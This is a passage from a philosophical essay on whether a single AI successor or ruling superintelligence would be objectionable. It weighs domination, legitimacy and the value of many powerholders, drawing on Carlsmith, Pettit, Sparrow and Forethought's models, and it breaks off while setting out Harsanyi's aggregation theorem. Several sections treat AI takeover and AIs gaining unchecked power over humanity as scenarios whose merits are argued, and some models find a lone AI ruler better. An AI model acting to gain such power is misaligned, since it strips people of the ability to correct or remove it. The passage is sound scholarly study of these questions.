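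Mill's argument relies on distinguishing a person's own desires from other desires. Desires are your own, he says, if they express your nature as your own culture has developed it, and someone with no desires of their own has no more character than a steam engine. Mill never had to consider a ruler who could design people's natures. A mind built to love geometry has a desire that expresses its nature perfectly, and he gives no test of whether that desire belongs to the mind or to its designer.

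### The neighbours who like paperclips

Mill's defence covers silly lives as well as admirable ones. In the essay *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether it also covers people who want to make paperclips. (Clippy is his name for the paperclip-making machine.)

He first separates two worries about AI that people often lump together. The first is that AIs will kill everyone, steal people's property and violently overthrow governments. The second is that they will gain power and steer the future by their own values, leaving it almost worthless. Giving an AI a nicer goal doesn't necessarily remove the first worry. A machine that wants to fill the universe with pleasure as efficiently as possible has as much reason as a paperclip-maker to take the atoms in human bodies, because a human body is an inefficient way to produce pleasure.

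Ordinary morality and law provide a great deal of guidance on the first worry. Killing, theft and violent coups cross boundaries that human cooperation depends on, and the victims may defend themselves with force that would otherwise be wrong. It is much less clear what guidance they provide on the second. To show this, Carlsmith imagines a liberal society much like ours with one extra group, the humans who like paperclips. They are kind and scrupulously law-abiding, but they mainly want to use their own money to make paperclips. They keep boxes of them in their backyards, and the richer ones own whole warehouses.

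Most liberals would leave them alone, just as they would people who collect stamps or listen to noise music. An objection to the warehouses would be what Carlsmith calls a meddling preference, a preference about what other people do in a space that is properly theirs. He points out that theories of how good the world is tend to imply such preferences, because they assess the whole world, including everyone's backyard. The Saturation View, for example, assigns less value to a garage full of paperclips than to the same garage with a happy string quartet in it, whoever owns the garage.

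There are limits to what people may do in private. Nobody may torture a child at home, and Carlsmith thinks the same should go for torturing digital minds on a personal computer. But these limits protect someone inside the boundary from having their own boundaries violated. They don't justify taking over a backyard because its owner is wasting it. Carlsmith finds it very plausible that a human who woke up in a peaceful civilisation of paperclip-makers, with no suffering and very little happiness, should mostly leave it alone.

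A narrow goal held by one group among many calls for tolerance, at least if the group respects everyone else. The case is harder when the group gets rich. Carlsmith supposes that the humans who like paperclips are cleverer and better organised than everyone else, and that they come to own most of the world through fair and voluntary trade. Everyone else is better off than they would have been and has a secure backyard that is very large by today's standards, but most of the future's resources go into paperclips.

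This case is close to the galaxy that is 99 per cent paperclips, with a peaceful history added. Carlsmith thinks that turning nearly everything within reach into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste, but he insists that it is a very different kind of bad outcome from one group killing the others and taking their things. He compares it to losing a race to settle empty territory, and adds that distant galaxies aren't ours to begin with. He would fight for joy and beauty in both cases, but he thinks only an attack justifies the kind of force people use against an invader.

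Carlsmith's view is awkward for anyone who rejects AI successors simply because their values differ from ours. If people already share the world with intelligent AIs whose interests matter morally, he thinks they should plausibly have some influence over the future. Excluding them for having different values would also justify excluding many humans, and in the limit the programmers might give power only to themselves. He also admits that liberal rules are not enough. A world could respect property and pass laws democratically after love, joy and even consciousness had disappeared, so someone who cares about these things has to keep enough power to preserve them.

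### Power that nobody uses

Carlsmith's example generously assumes that once the humans who like paperclips dominate the world, we somehow know they will go on respecting everyone else's boundaries. On the political philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, this knowledge would not be enough to make everyone else free.

According to Pettit, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in certain choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the interfering party to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. Because the definition requires only the capacity to interfere, domination can exist even if no interference ever takes place. A horse whose rider lets it go wherever it likes is still not free, because it depends on the rider's whim.

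Whether the paperclip-makers dominate their neighbours therefore depends on who could stop them. They may be enormously rich without dominating anyone, as long as independent courts, voters and police could protect a neighbour's backyard. But if they also own the courts and the police, everyone else depends on their goodwill, even if they never interfere with anyone's backyard.

Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's account to a superintelligence that wishes us well and concludes that we would be its pets. A kind owner may let a pet roam the house, but can withdraw that freedom at any time. Sparrow argues that an AI that interfered only for our good would still be a dictator, and that power is compatible with freedom only if the people under it can resist it. Asking our opinion first wouldn't be enough either. Citizens' ability to overthrow their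 government ultimately keeps it in check, and people who worry about superintelligence generally assume that nobody could overthrow one.

A designer might promise that the AI would never *want* to act against us. Sparrow concedes that such a guarantee pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he still thinks we would be unfree, because the AI could harm us if it wanted to. In his view, we would be free only if the AI's design made it impossible for it to want to harm us. There is little difference between that condition and the designer's promise. If nothing that could ever happen would make the AI want to harm us, it's hard to see what power over us it still has. Sparrow is more convincing when he doubts that anybody could build such limits into a superintelligence.

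He also describes what living as a pet might do to people. Citizens pass Pettit's "eyeball test" if they can look each other in the eye without needing to flatter or fear anyone. People who knew they survived only because an AI allowed it would try to please it, and would find it hard to plan while worrying about how it might respond. Sparrow thinks many women and employees will recognise the situation.

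Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that the same argument would give us a reason to hope that God doesn't exist. A perfectly good God could interfere in anybody's choices, and nobody could remove him from power, yet many people who value freedom hope such a God exists. Luck then imagines a decadent future humanity that uses AI to attack every alien civilisation that might one day threaten its comforts. In one version, the AI cannot act against humanity's interests, and humans destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In another, the AI stops them. The second future is clearly better, although its AI dominates humanity. Luck concludes that we should want as much freedom as possible, provided somebody can stop us when that is right. He adds that parents dominate their children and that they ought to do so.

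Luck grants that humanity is less free under such an AI, so he accepts that domination counts against it and denies only that this always decides the matter. His example also helps Pettit, because the humans in it are about to dominate or kill everyone else, and a republican has as much reason as Luck to want them stopped. The aliens need a check on humanity, but it doesn't follow that the check must be beyond anyone's control. Luck could reply that a decadent humanity would vote to abolish any check it could control.

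### The same lives under two arrangements

The Cosmos Institute's essay opens with two futures. In one, people lead varied lives and pursue their own aspirations. In the other, a designer has filled the world with copies of the highest-scoring life. The Institute expects most people to prefer the first, but the second is both uniform and designed, so the preference doesn't show which feature people object to. The paperclip example has the same fault. The remedy is to compare two futures that contain exactly the same lives and differ only in whether a designer chose them.

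Two imaginary worlds, Arranged and Independent, both contain the gardener, the mathematician and the singer, along with billions of other people. Every life in one world has an exact match in the other, down to each thought. In Arranged, a planner chose the circumstances that led each person to their life, and it could change or end any of this at any time. In Independent, people arrived at their lives through their own choices and their dealings with each other, and nobody has unchecked power over anybody else.

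The Saturation View gives both worlds the same score because the same experiences occur in each. The worlds have equal variety and welfare, so caring about variety or people's welfare can't explain a preference for Independent. But we have to rule out two other explanations before we can attribute that preference to control.

1. People may be afraid that the planner will change its mind. So suppose that it never will, and that we, who are comparing the worlds, know this.
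2. People may dislike deception. If everyone in both worlds believes that there is no planner, the people in Arranged are badly mistaken about their lives. So suppose instead that everyone in both worlds has the same inconclusive evidence of a planner and keeps an open mind.

(We can't simply tell the people in Arranged the truth. They might begin to flatter the planner, as Sparrow expects, and then the lives would no longer match.)

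The worlds now differ in how the lives came about and in what could have happened instead. If the singer in Independent had wanted to give up music and study law, nobody could have stopped her on a whim. In Arranged, the planner could have stopped her or kept the wish from occurring to her. Some people will feel that an unused power over a wish nobody has can't make a world worse. They should be indifferent between the two worlds, and if they are, they don't object to control as such. Anyone who still prefers Independent objects to control as such, or to something very close to it.

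The phrase "something very close" is needed because the planner in Arranged both shaped everyone's life and retains the power to interfere. We can separate these by imagining a retired planner, which arranged every life and then dismantled itself, and an idle ruler, which arranged nothing but could overrule anyone. Humboldt's remark about oppression through circumstances applies to the retired planner, while Pettit's theory applies to the idle ruler. Of these two worlds, only the idle ruler's has unified control today.

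A defender of the retired planner might say that nobody chooses their parents, schooling or native language. A critic then has to explain why being shaped by design is worse than being shaped by chance. The critic might answer that a planner makes people serve its purposes, whereas chance has none. But many parents have plans for their children, and the children can still grow up to lead their own lives. The idle ruler is therefore the better test of an objection to control, because nobody can blame it for anything except its power.

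Even a firm preference for Independent shows only that control matters when everything else is equal. We would have to make Arranged better to find out how much it matters. Some people might switch if its lives were one per cent happier, and others only if Independent also suffered a terrible war every century. Sparrow thinks the benefits of a friendly AI would need to be spectacular to justify giving up our freedom, though he accepts that in some circumstances we should agree to it. The plurality objection is that an AI successor would be *unacceptable*, and treating control as a tie-breaker is not enough to show that.

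### Correct decisions that nobody can contest

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that even if a ruler always used its power correctly, its decisions would lack legitimacy.

Most of their paper is about a practical failure. Developers usually train an AI as if the world won't react to it, but people, institutions and other AIs do. In one of their examples, three competing reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users, the restaurants' own AIs respond by overbooking, and fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables. Trivedi and colleagues doubt that an AI could predict these reactions, which would be the natural remedy, partly because people who know that a system is forecasting their behaviour may change what they do.

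They then suppose that a superintelligence could predict every reaction perfectly. In an open society, they argue, people affected by an important decision must be able to contribute what they know, contest the outcome and demand reasons. An AI that imposes the right answer skips these steps. It also has to favour some values over others, and so settles disagreements that democracies deliberately leave open. The paper treats these requirements as constraints on any solution, so an AI can't make up for breaking them by being more accurate.

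If two villages dispute a field and an AI awards it to the one that would have won a fair hearing, the losers end up no worse off than a hearing would have left them. But they have no reasons to examine and cannot appeal, and if they ask why they should accept the decision, the only answer is that the AI is usually right. Many people will think the losers have a complaint, though perhaps a small one if the AI is never wrong.

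Part of the paper's case for legitimacy is practical, and this part is weakest against a very powerful ruler. According to Trivedi and colleagues, an arrangement works only while people accept it, and people who think it illegitimate resist it or withdraw. A superintelligence might be able to prevent resistance, or to make everyone content. In partial answer to the second possibility, the paper argues that what people want depends partly on the systems they live with, so a system that satisfies their wants may really be shaping those wants. If an AI has manufactured the villagers' contentment, their acceptance is poor evidence that it treated them fairly. But that is a moral claim about what people are owed, and it needs support other than the prediction that illegitimate rule will collapse.

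### Self-government and local tyrants

None of these arguments applies to every world with unified control. In Bostrom's democratic world republic, the inhabitants make the decisions and can hold hearings, publish reasons and vote officials out. Pettit's account allows for this, since the laws of a well-ordered republic have to respect the citizens' interests and citizens can challenge those laws. The legitimacy argument is also against *unilateral* decisions, and a world government can consult people as easily as a small one.

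Sparrow's final check, the citizens' ability to overthrow their government, seems to conflict with Bostrom's definition, because a singleton can defeat any internal threat to its supremacy. The conflict disappears if the citizens are the supreme agency. They could then dismiss everyone who governs in their name, and no faction could seize power from the citizens as a whole. But someone has to enforce the dismissal, and if the republic relies on machines for its police and army, the citizens are in charge only as long as the machines obey them.

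A minority may still have reason to worry. One per cent of the population could vote in every election for a thousand years without changing a result. Mill feared the rule of public opinion for this reason, and regretted the loss of independent powers in society that had an interest in protecting unpopular views. Dissenters today can sometimes leave. Carlsmith mentions the German scientists who ended up working on the Manhattan Project rather than for the Nazis. Dissenters in a world republic would have nowhere else to go, so its courts and constitutional rights would have to give minorities the protection that borders sometimes give them now.

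Having many powers does not guarantee freedom either. If a hundred independent AI civilisations each had an absolute ruler, everyone except the rulers would live at somebody's mercy. As Luck notes, Pettit's theory covers private power as well as state power, so people can be dominated at home or at work under any system of government. Trivedi and colleagues concede that "decentralization alone guarantees nothing", but also warn that a single system has no backup if its values are subtly wrong.

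Mill thought that people could lose their individuality without any ruler. He wrote that whatever crushes individuality is despotism, and he included custom and the opinion of neighbours. He also thought that even despotism does not do its worst while individuality survives under it. By that standard, a distant emperor who ignores how people live could be less despotic than a village where neighbours watch each other closely. A central power can even reduce domination by protecting people from whoever rules them locally. Carlsmith accepts that outsiders may sometimes cross a border to stop atrocities, but in a world with no common authority, this depends on somebody being willing and able to do it.

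So people who consistently object to control must object to unchecked power wherever it occurs. They have to reject both a benevolent AI ruler that nobody can remove and the hundred absolute rulers, but they can accept a world republic that answers to its citizens. Replacing one AI successor with several would not by itself satisfy them. Ten rival superintelligences might prevent any one of them from dominating the rest, but a human dealing with any one of them would still be about as helpless as under a single ruler, unless the other nine had some reason to take the human's side.

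## The view that plurality guards against moral error

On a third reading, the plurality objection to an AI successor is that if the world's only ruler is wrong about what matters, nobody else has the power to do better. Ten rival superintelligences would at least be unlikely to share all their mistakes. Someone who takes this view dislikes a single ruler or a single goal for roughly the reason that a careful investor dislikes putting all her savings into one company. They need not think that variety is good in itself, or that people have a right to run their own lives.

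### Eggs in one basket

Bostrom wrote in his paper on singletons that states can turn bad, but that if a singleton turns bad, a whole civilisation does too. When a state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, the outside world limits the damage. More successful competitors may overtake it, other states may intervene or invade, and some of its people may emigrate. Technology from abroad may eventually reach it, and the example of more flourishing societies can inspire reform or revolution. A singleton has no outside world, so a bad one would lack all these protections.

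However, these protections work only if the independent powers also have different values. Any of the hundred paperclip civilisations could invade another, but none would do so to stop the paperclips. Emigrants would find the same factories everywhere, and there would be no better society to imitate. Under unified value nobody with any power sees the mistake, while under unified control people may see it but be unable to correct it. This view therefore counts against both, but only because of their likely consequences.

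Competition also corrects some failures better than others. It puts poor states at a disadvantage, but a state that grew rich on the labour of miserable digital minds might overtake its kinder neighbours. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill point out in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), their essay for Forethought, that mistreated groups have themselves brought about much of our moral progress by protesting, striking and persuading people. Chickens can't do any of this, and humans slaughter some 200 million of them a day. Designers could also make digital minds that never complain about their servitude, or even enjoy it, though the servitude might still be bad. Such mistakes are likely to last unless somebody with different values takes up the victims' cause.

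For this reason some philosophers treat moral disagreement as a way of finding things out. Gaus (2018) calls moral diversity "a critical resource for free societies to discover better ways of living". *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), a blog post by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, describes a draft paper in which Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen argue that society benefits when some people develop unusual moral visions. Most of these visions will be mistaken, but people may eventually recognise a few as advances.

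Bostrom did not oppose singletons as such. He thought that a good one might deliberately keep different societies within it as a safeguard, and that a world without one might slide into arms races or evolve into something terrible that nobody chose. Anyone who prefers many powers therefore needs a reason to think that moral error is likely and that many powers would handle it better than one.

### Why the right values may not win by themselves

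If any sufficiently intelligent ruler would discover the right values and act on them, one ruler would do as well as a thousand. MacAskill has been surprised by how many people believe something close to this, including people who doubt that there are objective moral truths, as he reports in a summary of the essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*

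The essay argues against this view. It assumes that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so getting one important thing wrong could lose most of it. Reaching such a future by agreement would require most people with power to arrive at an accurate view of what is good and to care enough to act on it.

Almost everyone favours health, wealth and freedom, but this is weak evidence that people share the same ultimate values, because these things are useful for nearly any goal. Someone who thinks well-being is pleasure and someone who thinks it is getting what you want will work together to cure diseases. Once the diseases are cured, the first may want to redesign minds for undifferentiated bliss, which would leave those minds with few wants for the second to satisfy. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who walk ten metres from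 the same spot in any direction are still close together, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction leaves them far apart.

The essay suggests that the spread of democracy and the abolition of slavery may have explanations other than people converging on the truth. Liberal values may have spread in one large wave of change that could have gone differently. Or they may suit industrial economies that need human labour, in which case they might not survive once machines replace that labour. Pressure to conform may also have played a part. In 1890, when the US federal government was pressing the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, the Church's president received a revelation that it should do so, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

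The main argument is a dilemma about whether objective moral truths exist. If they do, they will probably strike most people as strange, and people may avoid learning them or learn them and not care. If they don't, nothing leads people with different starting points to the same view. Two utilitarians who agree that pleasure is the only good would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which kinds of brain produce it most efficiently, and which of a vast number of possible experiences is best. Leibo and colleagues, in *Societal and technological progress*, also reject as doubtful the assumption that rational agents would converge on a single ethics under ideal conditions.

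The first half of the dilemma is weaker against an AI successor than against humans. A designer could try to build a machine that follows the moral truth, however strange it is. But the designer would have to want such a machine. According to the essay, politicians choose advisers who broadly share their outlook, and ask them how to act on it rather than whether it is wrong.

Wealth might lead some people to do good where argument can't. People tire of spending on themselves, so anyone with even a slight wish to do good might eventually spend most of a vast fortune on it. The evidence so far is discouraging. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the total wealth of billionaires at about $16 trillion, which yields $800 billion a year at a real return of 5 per cent. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. Some selfish wants may also have no limit, such as a desire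 to own as many galaxies as possible.

### Moral trade

Even if only a minority of powerful people ever care about the right things, they may get most of what they want by trading with people who care about something else. This is moral trade, an exchange in which parties with different values each gain by their own standards. In one of the essay's examples, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world has improved.

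The gains from trade between civilisations could be enormous. For example, if most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia in the Milky Way and care little about anywhere else, while a small group of utilitarians wants to create as much happiness as possible and doesn't mind where, the majority can keep the Milky Way and the utilitarians can take the other galaxies. Each side then gets almost everything it wanted. Groups can also trade because they differ in patience or in willingness to take risks. Sometimes they can share the same resources, as when people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Superintelligent assistants could find such bargains and might make unbreakable contracts.

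Similar values can make trade harder. If two groups both care about worship but disagree about which god to worship, neither has much to offer the other, and both would do better to trade with an environmentalist. A paperclip-maker is also a poor trading partner, because it can use every atom within reach and no one else can use the atoms it takes. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that many groups could become like this after satisfying their more modest wants. There might then be little worth trading even among groups with many different values.

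Threats are another danger when power is divided. If Bob hates cruelty to animals and Alice doesn't care about it, she can threaten to mistreat many animals unless he gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never existed. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of what they own even if nobody carries out a threat. And if bad things weigh more heavily than good ones, a few executed threats could cancel most of the value of the future. This counts against dividing power as a protection, because a ruler without rivals has nobody to extort it.

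Trade also fails if the rules forbid it. A majority could ban whatever a minority values most. Most rich countries, for example, have criminalised MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might consider among the best goods money can buy. A democratic world republic could make this mistake everywhere at once.

MacAskill's best guess is that the future will on average achieve 5 to 10 per cent of its potential value if humanity survives. He had put the figure below 1 per cent in an earlier book. He thinks partial agreement combined with trade is the most likely route to a future that is close to the best possible.

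### How many powerholders would be best

Moorhouse and MacAskill also count concentrated power among the obstacles to trade. If very few people have power, it is less likely that any of them holds the right values. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* uses several simple models to estimate the best number of powerholders, meaning people or AI systems with a real share of control over how future resources are used. The estimate is roughly 10,000 to a million, provided that powerholders differ from one another as much as randomly chosen living humans do.

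The first model, which the post credits to MacAskill, has three kinds of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas" have the correct values and want to fill the universe with diverse flourishing beings. "Rivals" also want vast resources, but for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves or a pristine, empty cosmos. "Easygoers", who are by far the most common, want a good life nearby and care little about distant galaxies, so these stay cheap when the powerholders auction off space. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals, all equally rich, the share of possible value that the future achieves is

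B / (R + B)

Let p be the chance that a powerholder is a bodhisattva and q the chance that they are a rival. With N powerholders drawn at random, the expected share is

p / (p + q) × (1 − (1 − p − q)^N)

The first factor is the average share that goes to bodhisattvas when anyone wants the distant galaxies. The second is the chance that at least one powerholder is either a bodhisattva or a rival. If both kinds occur once in 10,000 people, the first factor is one half. With 100 powerholders, the chance of having either kind is 2 per cent, so the expected share is about 1 per cent. It rises to 43 per cent with 10,000 powerholders and 50 per cent with a million. Beyond that, adding powerholders would make the result steadier without raising the expected share.

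The number of powerholders matters only because of trade. Suppose that nobody trades, and that the future is good in proportion to the power that bodhisattvas hold. One randomly chosen ruler has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a bodhisattva and making everything go well. A million powerholders will include about 100 bodhisattvas, who together hold a ten-thousandth of the resources. The expected value is 0.01 per cent in both cases. A commenter called OscarD made this point to MacAskill, adding that a smaller group only increases the variance, which is bad on average if the first bit of power in good hands does more than later bits. MacAskill replied that this was the argument he had meant. Diversifying an investment makes returns steadier without raising their average. Spreading power can also raise the average, but only where a few good people can buy what nobody else wants.

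Rivals also need to be rare. If one powerholder in ten is a rival and one in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, the expected share is about 0.1 per cent, and it is no higher with a million powerholders than with 100. For such cases, Forethought turns to things that everyone values a little.

### Goods that everyone values a little

A moral public good, as Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* defines it, is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Suppose each person gets one unit of benefit from every unit spent on a private project, such as statues of themselves, and m units from every unit that anyone spends on the public good. A person's total benefit is

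u = x + m × y

where x is spending on that person's own project and y is everybody's spending on the public good. Let N people have one unit to spend each. If they all build statues, each gets a benefit of 1. If they all pay for the public good, y equals N and each gets m × N. The second arrangement is at least as good for everybody when N ≥ 1/m. If people care a thousandth as much about the public good as about their statues, a thousand of them break even by pooling their money, and 10,000 are ten times better off. Somebody still has to enforce the agreement, because each person would do best to build statues while the others paid.

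Forethought guesses that m lies somewhere between one in a million and 1, with every tenfold range equally likely. On that guess, there is a one in six chance that ten powerholders are enough, an even chance that a thousand are, and certainty that a million are. This is one reason the post's estimate stops at around a million.

Adding people can also end a deal. In a variation on one of the post's examples, ten people from ten nations value copies of themselves at 1 per unit, the glory of their own nation at 0.8, and blissful minds at 0.11. If all ten fund blissful minds, each gets 1.1, which is more than the 1 each would get by making copies. Then twenty compatriots of one of them arrive, tripling the number of powerholders without adding a nation. These 21 people can get 16.8 each by funding their nation's glory, against at most 3.3 if all 30 people fund blissful minds, so they leave the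 agreement. The other nine would get only 0.99 each by continuing, so they go back to making copies of themselves.

### One ruler who examines every view

Diversity might also improve people's values, rather than just representing more of them. Someone who took control of the world alone could end up among flatterers who depended on him completely, and would seldom hear a forceful argument that he was wrong. If he shared power with equals, they could argue with him. Forethought thinks most of this benefit comes from going from one powerholder to between ten and a hundred, provided they talk to each other and don't retreat into separate circles of friends and sycophantic AIs.

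A larger group might include someone who champions a rare view containing an insight everyone else has missed. For example, most people might care mainly about consciousness and have overlooked a different kind of good. The view's champion could use AI labour to develop the best version of it and then try to persuade the others.

But one exceptionally open-minded powerholder could replace many champions. Forethought imagines "superreflectors", who would tell their superintelligent AIs to build the strongest case for every known human value system and to invent millions of new ones. It guesses that between one in ten and one in 10,000 powerholders would do this. If so, a group of more than 10,000 powerholders would almost certainly include a superreflector, and extra champions would add little.

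This challenges the whole view, because the makers of an AI successor could try to design a superreflector rather than draw a ruler at random from the population. If they succeeded, that one ruler would consider every argument that thousands of powerholders could produce. It would still have to judge those arguments, and Moorhouse and MacAskill note that a method of reflection has settings, such as how much weight to give intuitions against simplicity, and how far arguments can move you from your starting views. A ruler with the wrong settings could consider a million value systems fairly, by its own standards, and reject the right one every time. Several superreflectors with different settings would be safer, though a few might be enough.

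### Dangerous powerholders

Every extra powerholder might also be somebody terrible. Forethought adds "destroyers" to the first model, each of whom can ruin everything alone, perhaps by starting a wasteful race through space or by triggering a physical process that destroys the universe. A single destroyer brings the total value to zero. If d is the chance that a powerholder is a destroyer, the expected share becomes

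p / (p + q) × ((1 − d)^N − (1 − p − q − d)^N)

If bodhisattvas and rivals remain at one in 10,000 each and one powerholder in 100,000 is a destroyer, the expected share with 100 powerholders is still about 1 per cent, because the main risk is that nobody good is present. The share rises to 39 per cent with 10,000 powerholders, then falls to 18 per cent with 100,000 and 0.002 per cent with a million, who would almost certainly include a destroyer. Forethought guesses that between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million powerholders would be a destroyer. On that guess, it finds that extra powerholders help up to about 10,000 and do harm after that.

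Forethought gives this model less weight than the others because it thinks a single actor probably couldn't do so much damage. Other powerholders could, for example, refuse to let somebody leave the solar system without a verifiable commitment. If there is only a one in ten chance that a single actor could do that much damage, the expected share is about 43 per cent with 10,000 powerholders and 45 per cent with a million, so the larger number is once again slightly better.

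Even without destroyers, more actors could mean more bad things as well as more good ones, as Moorhouse said in his reply to OscarD. He also said that, on views where the first good things matter most, bad things tend to weigh especially heavily.

### How far to trust the estimate

The rate of bodhisattvas is a product of three guesses. Forethought supposes that 0.1 to 50 per cent of people have a strong enough commitment to doing good, that 10 to 50 per cent of those would reflect in the right way, and that 1 to 100 per cent of those would start from the right intuitions. Multiplying the low figures gives one person in a million, and multiplying the high ones gives one in four. The results of the first model change accordingly, if rivals are always as common as bodhisattvas:

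| Powerholders | One of each per 100 people | One of each per 10,000 | One of each per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 43% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 43% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 50% | 43% |

A group of 100 is nearly ideal in the first column and nearly hopeless in the last, and nobody knows which column describes our situation. In all three columns, one randomly chosen ruler is a terrible bet. Forethought concludes that preventing coups by small groups is more important than preventing milder concentrations of power, such as rising inequality.

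The post admits that the models leave out a lot, including the unfairness of concentrated power, the illegitimate ways people often get it, and how those methods tend to select people with bad values. The models also assume that the correct view is linear, meaning twice the resources always do twice as much good. If returns diminish, the case for diversity is probably stronger. For reasons like these, the author's best guess is that the ideal amount of diversity is higher than the models imply.

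A caveat that matters more for AI successors is that the models treat powerholders as independent draws from living humans. People who seize power together tend to be colleagues with similar backgrounds, so a hundred of them might count as only a handful of randomly chosen people. By the same reasoning, a million copies of one AI would count as roughly one powerholder, even if each governed a separate planet and none could overrule the others. A million AIs that differed as much as people do, and were as likely as people to have good values, would do as well in the models as a million humans.

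### If the correct values were known

Suppose that we somehow knew the correct values, and knew that a particular AI held them and would never lose them. Under the first model, letting that AI rule alone would then clearly be best. A single bodhisattva with no rivals achieves all of the future's possible value, while a million randomly chosen powerholders would achieve only half. Other powers would only compete for resources, and one of them might be a destroyer.

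A single ruler can be the better choice even if it isn't certain to have the right values. If bodhisattvas and rivals are equally common and there are no destroyers, a ruler who is 60 per cent likely to have the right values does better on average than a million powerholders. If one powerholder in ten is a rival, plurality achieves so little that a ruler with a 1 per cent chance of being right would do better. Choosing such a ruler looks reckless, partly because the model settles everything in a single auction, while Bostrom's protections work over time. Neighbours who see a society fail can learn from it, and people who find they have backed the wrong view can change sides, but a mistaken ruler that nobody can remove may lock in its mistake for good. The model leaves out the value of keeping it possible to correct mistakes, which is a benefit of plurality.

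We could also know the correct values without knowing whether an AI had them. Its makers could describe the values correctly and still build something that followed a slightly different version. An AI with the right values could also be badly wrong about the facts, such as which machines are conscious. Independent powers would still help catch such errors, so most of this objection holds until we can check the ruling AI as well as the moral theory.

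If we suppose that every check has succeeded, there is no moral error left for plurality to guard against. The correct values might require that people lead varied lives or govern themselves, but a ruler that held those values would act accordingly. Any remaining objection to that ruler is an objection to its power. Someone who still objects to the world it makes must think either that uniformity is bad in itself or that we have not found the correct values.

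## Whether a single agency can protect many values

A single agency can leave room for many values without knowing which are correct. It could enforce a few rules and otherwise let people live as they like, or it could find out what everybody wants and try to serve them all. The more it decides for people, the more its method of combining their values matters, and some natural methods give everything to one side.

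### Enforcing only background rules

The least ambitious design is a superintelligence that keeps the peace so discreetly that people hardly notice it. Bostrom thinks it would be a mistake to assume that every singleton would share the tendency of large human bureaucracies to micromanage and expand their own powers.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick described what the rules might be. He doubted that one kind of community could be best for everybody, so his utopia is a framework in which people can found communities of any kind and leave them when they like. A community can ban private property or require daily prayer, as long as its members stay by choice. A central authority stops communities from invading one another, settles their disputes and protects the right to leave. Nozick had human institutions in mind, but a superintelligence could do the same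 job and would be harder to defy.

Such rules protect people's choices, but not necessarily the things they value. If all the children in a village of weavers move to the city, the craft dies out even though nobody has broken a rule. People who object only to imposed uniformity can accept this, but those who want many values to survive need a ruler that does more, perhaps guaranteeing each way of life some land and an income.

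Even a minimal ruler might have to interfere with things that look harmless. Suppose that a digital mind copies itself once a day, that every copy does the same, and that none of them devotes any resources to music or friendship. After a month there are about a billion of them, although they have never attacked anyone. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could prevent bad evolutionary outcomes by changing which traits help a being to spread. It would then be deciding how many descendants each being may have, which is a large role for a ruler that is supposed to go unnoticed.

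### Giving each group a share

A ruler could also divide the world's resources among groups with different values and let each group spend its share as it likes. According to the second fundamental theorem of welfare economics, a government can bring about any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and then letting people trade. An outcome is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. The theorem's main condition is convexity, which means roughly that people like mixtures at least as much as extremes and that producers gain no advantage from size. If the theorem applied, a ruler could distribute the galaxies at the start and leave the rest to moral trade.

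Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, argues that the theorem needs further conditions once some of the traders are superintelligent. Some rights are non-fungible, meaning that no quantity of goods could make up for losing them. For example, a person might refuse to let another mind edit their convictions, however many planets they were offered. A ruler can't protect such a right by paying compensation, so it has to enforce it directly. A superintelligent trader might also change what its neighbours want. Ordinary markets don't charge for this interference, which, unlike pollution, changes the standard by which people judge damage.

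Deciding who should get a share is also hard when minds can copy, merge and split. Suppose ten groups of equal size start with ten units each, and the ruler redivides the units each century in proportion to population. A group that copies its members until they make up nine tenths of the population will get 90 of the 100 units. If the ruler gives each group an equal share instead, a group can gain by splitting in two. The ruler could fix the list of claimants on the first day, but then anyone with a new set of values starts with nothing.

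Division works best for people who mainly care about what happens to them and their neighbours, such as someone who wants a plot of land for a garden. It works less well for someone who wants no animal to suffer anywhere. Even if their own region has no factory farms, they will still object if the next region is full of them. When people hold values like this, the ruler can't just separate them and has to weigh their claims against each other.

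### One ranking for everybody

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain conditions, there is only one way to do the weighing. The conditions are these:

1. Each person's preferences between uncertain prospects satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, so a utility function can represent them.
2. The ruler's preferences satisfy the same axioms.
3. Everyone agrees on how likely each outcome is.
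4. If everybody is indifferent between two prospects, so is the ruler.

The ruler's utility function must then be a weighted sum of everybody else's:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

If the ruler also prefers one prospect to another whenever somebody prefers it and nobody objects, every weight is positive.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives a version for a machine that acts for two people, Alice and Bob, and can choose between policies at random. Each policy is a point on a graph, with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other. By choosing at random between two policies, the machine can reach any point on the line between them, so the reachable points form a shape without dents. An efficient policy lies on the outer edge of this shape. A straight line can touch the edge there without cutting into the shape, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

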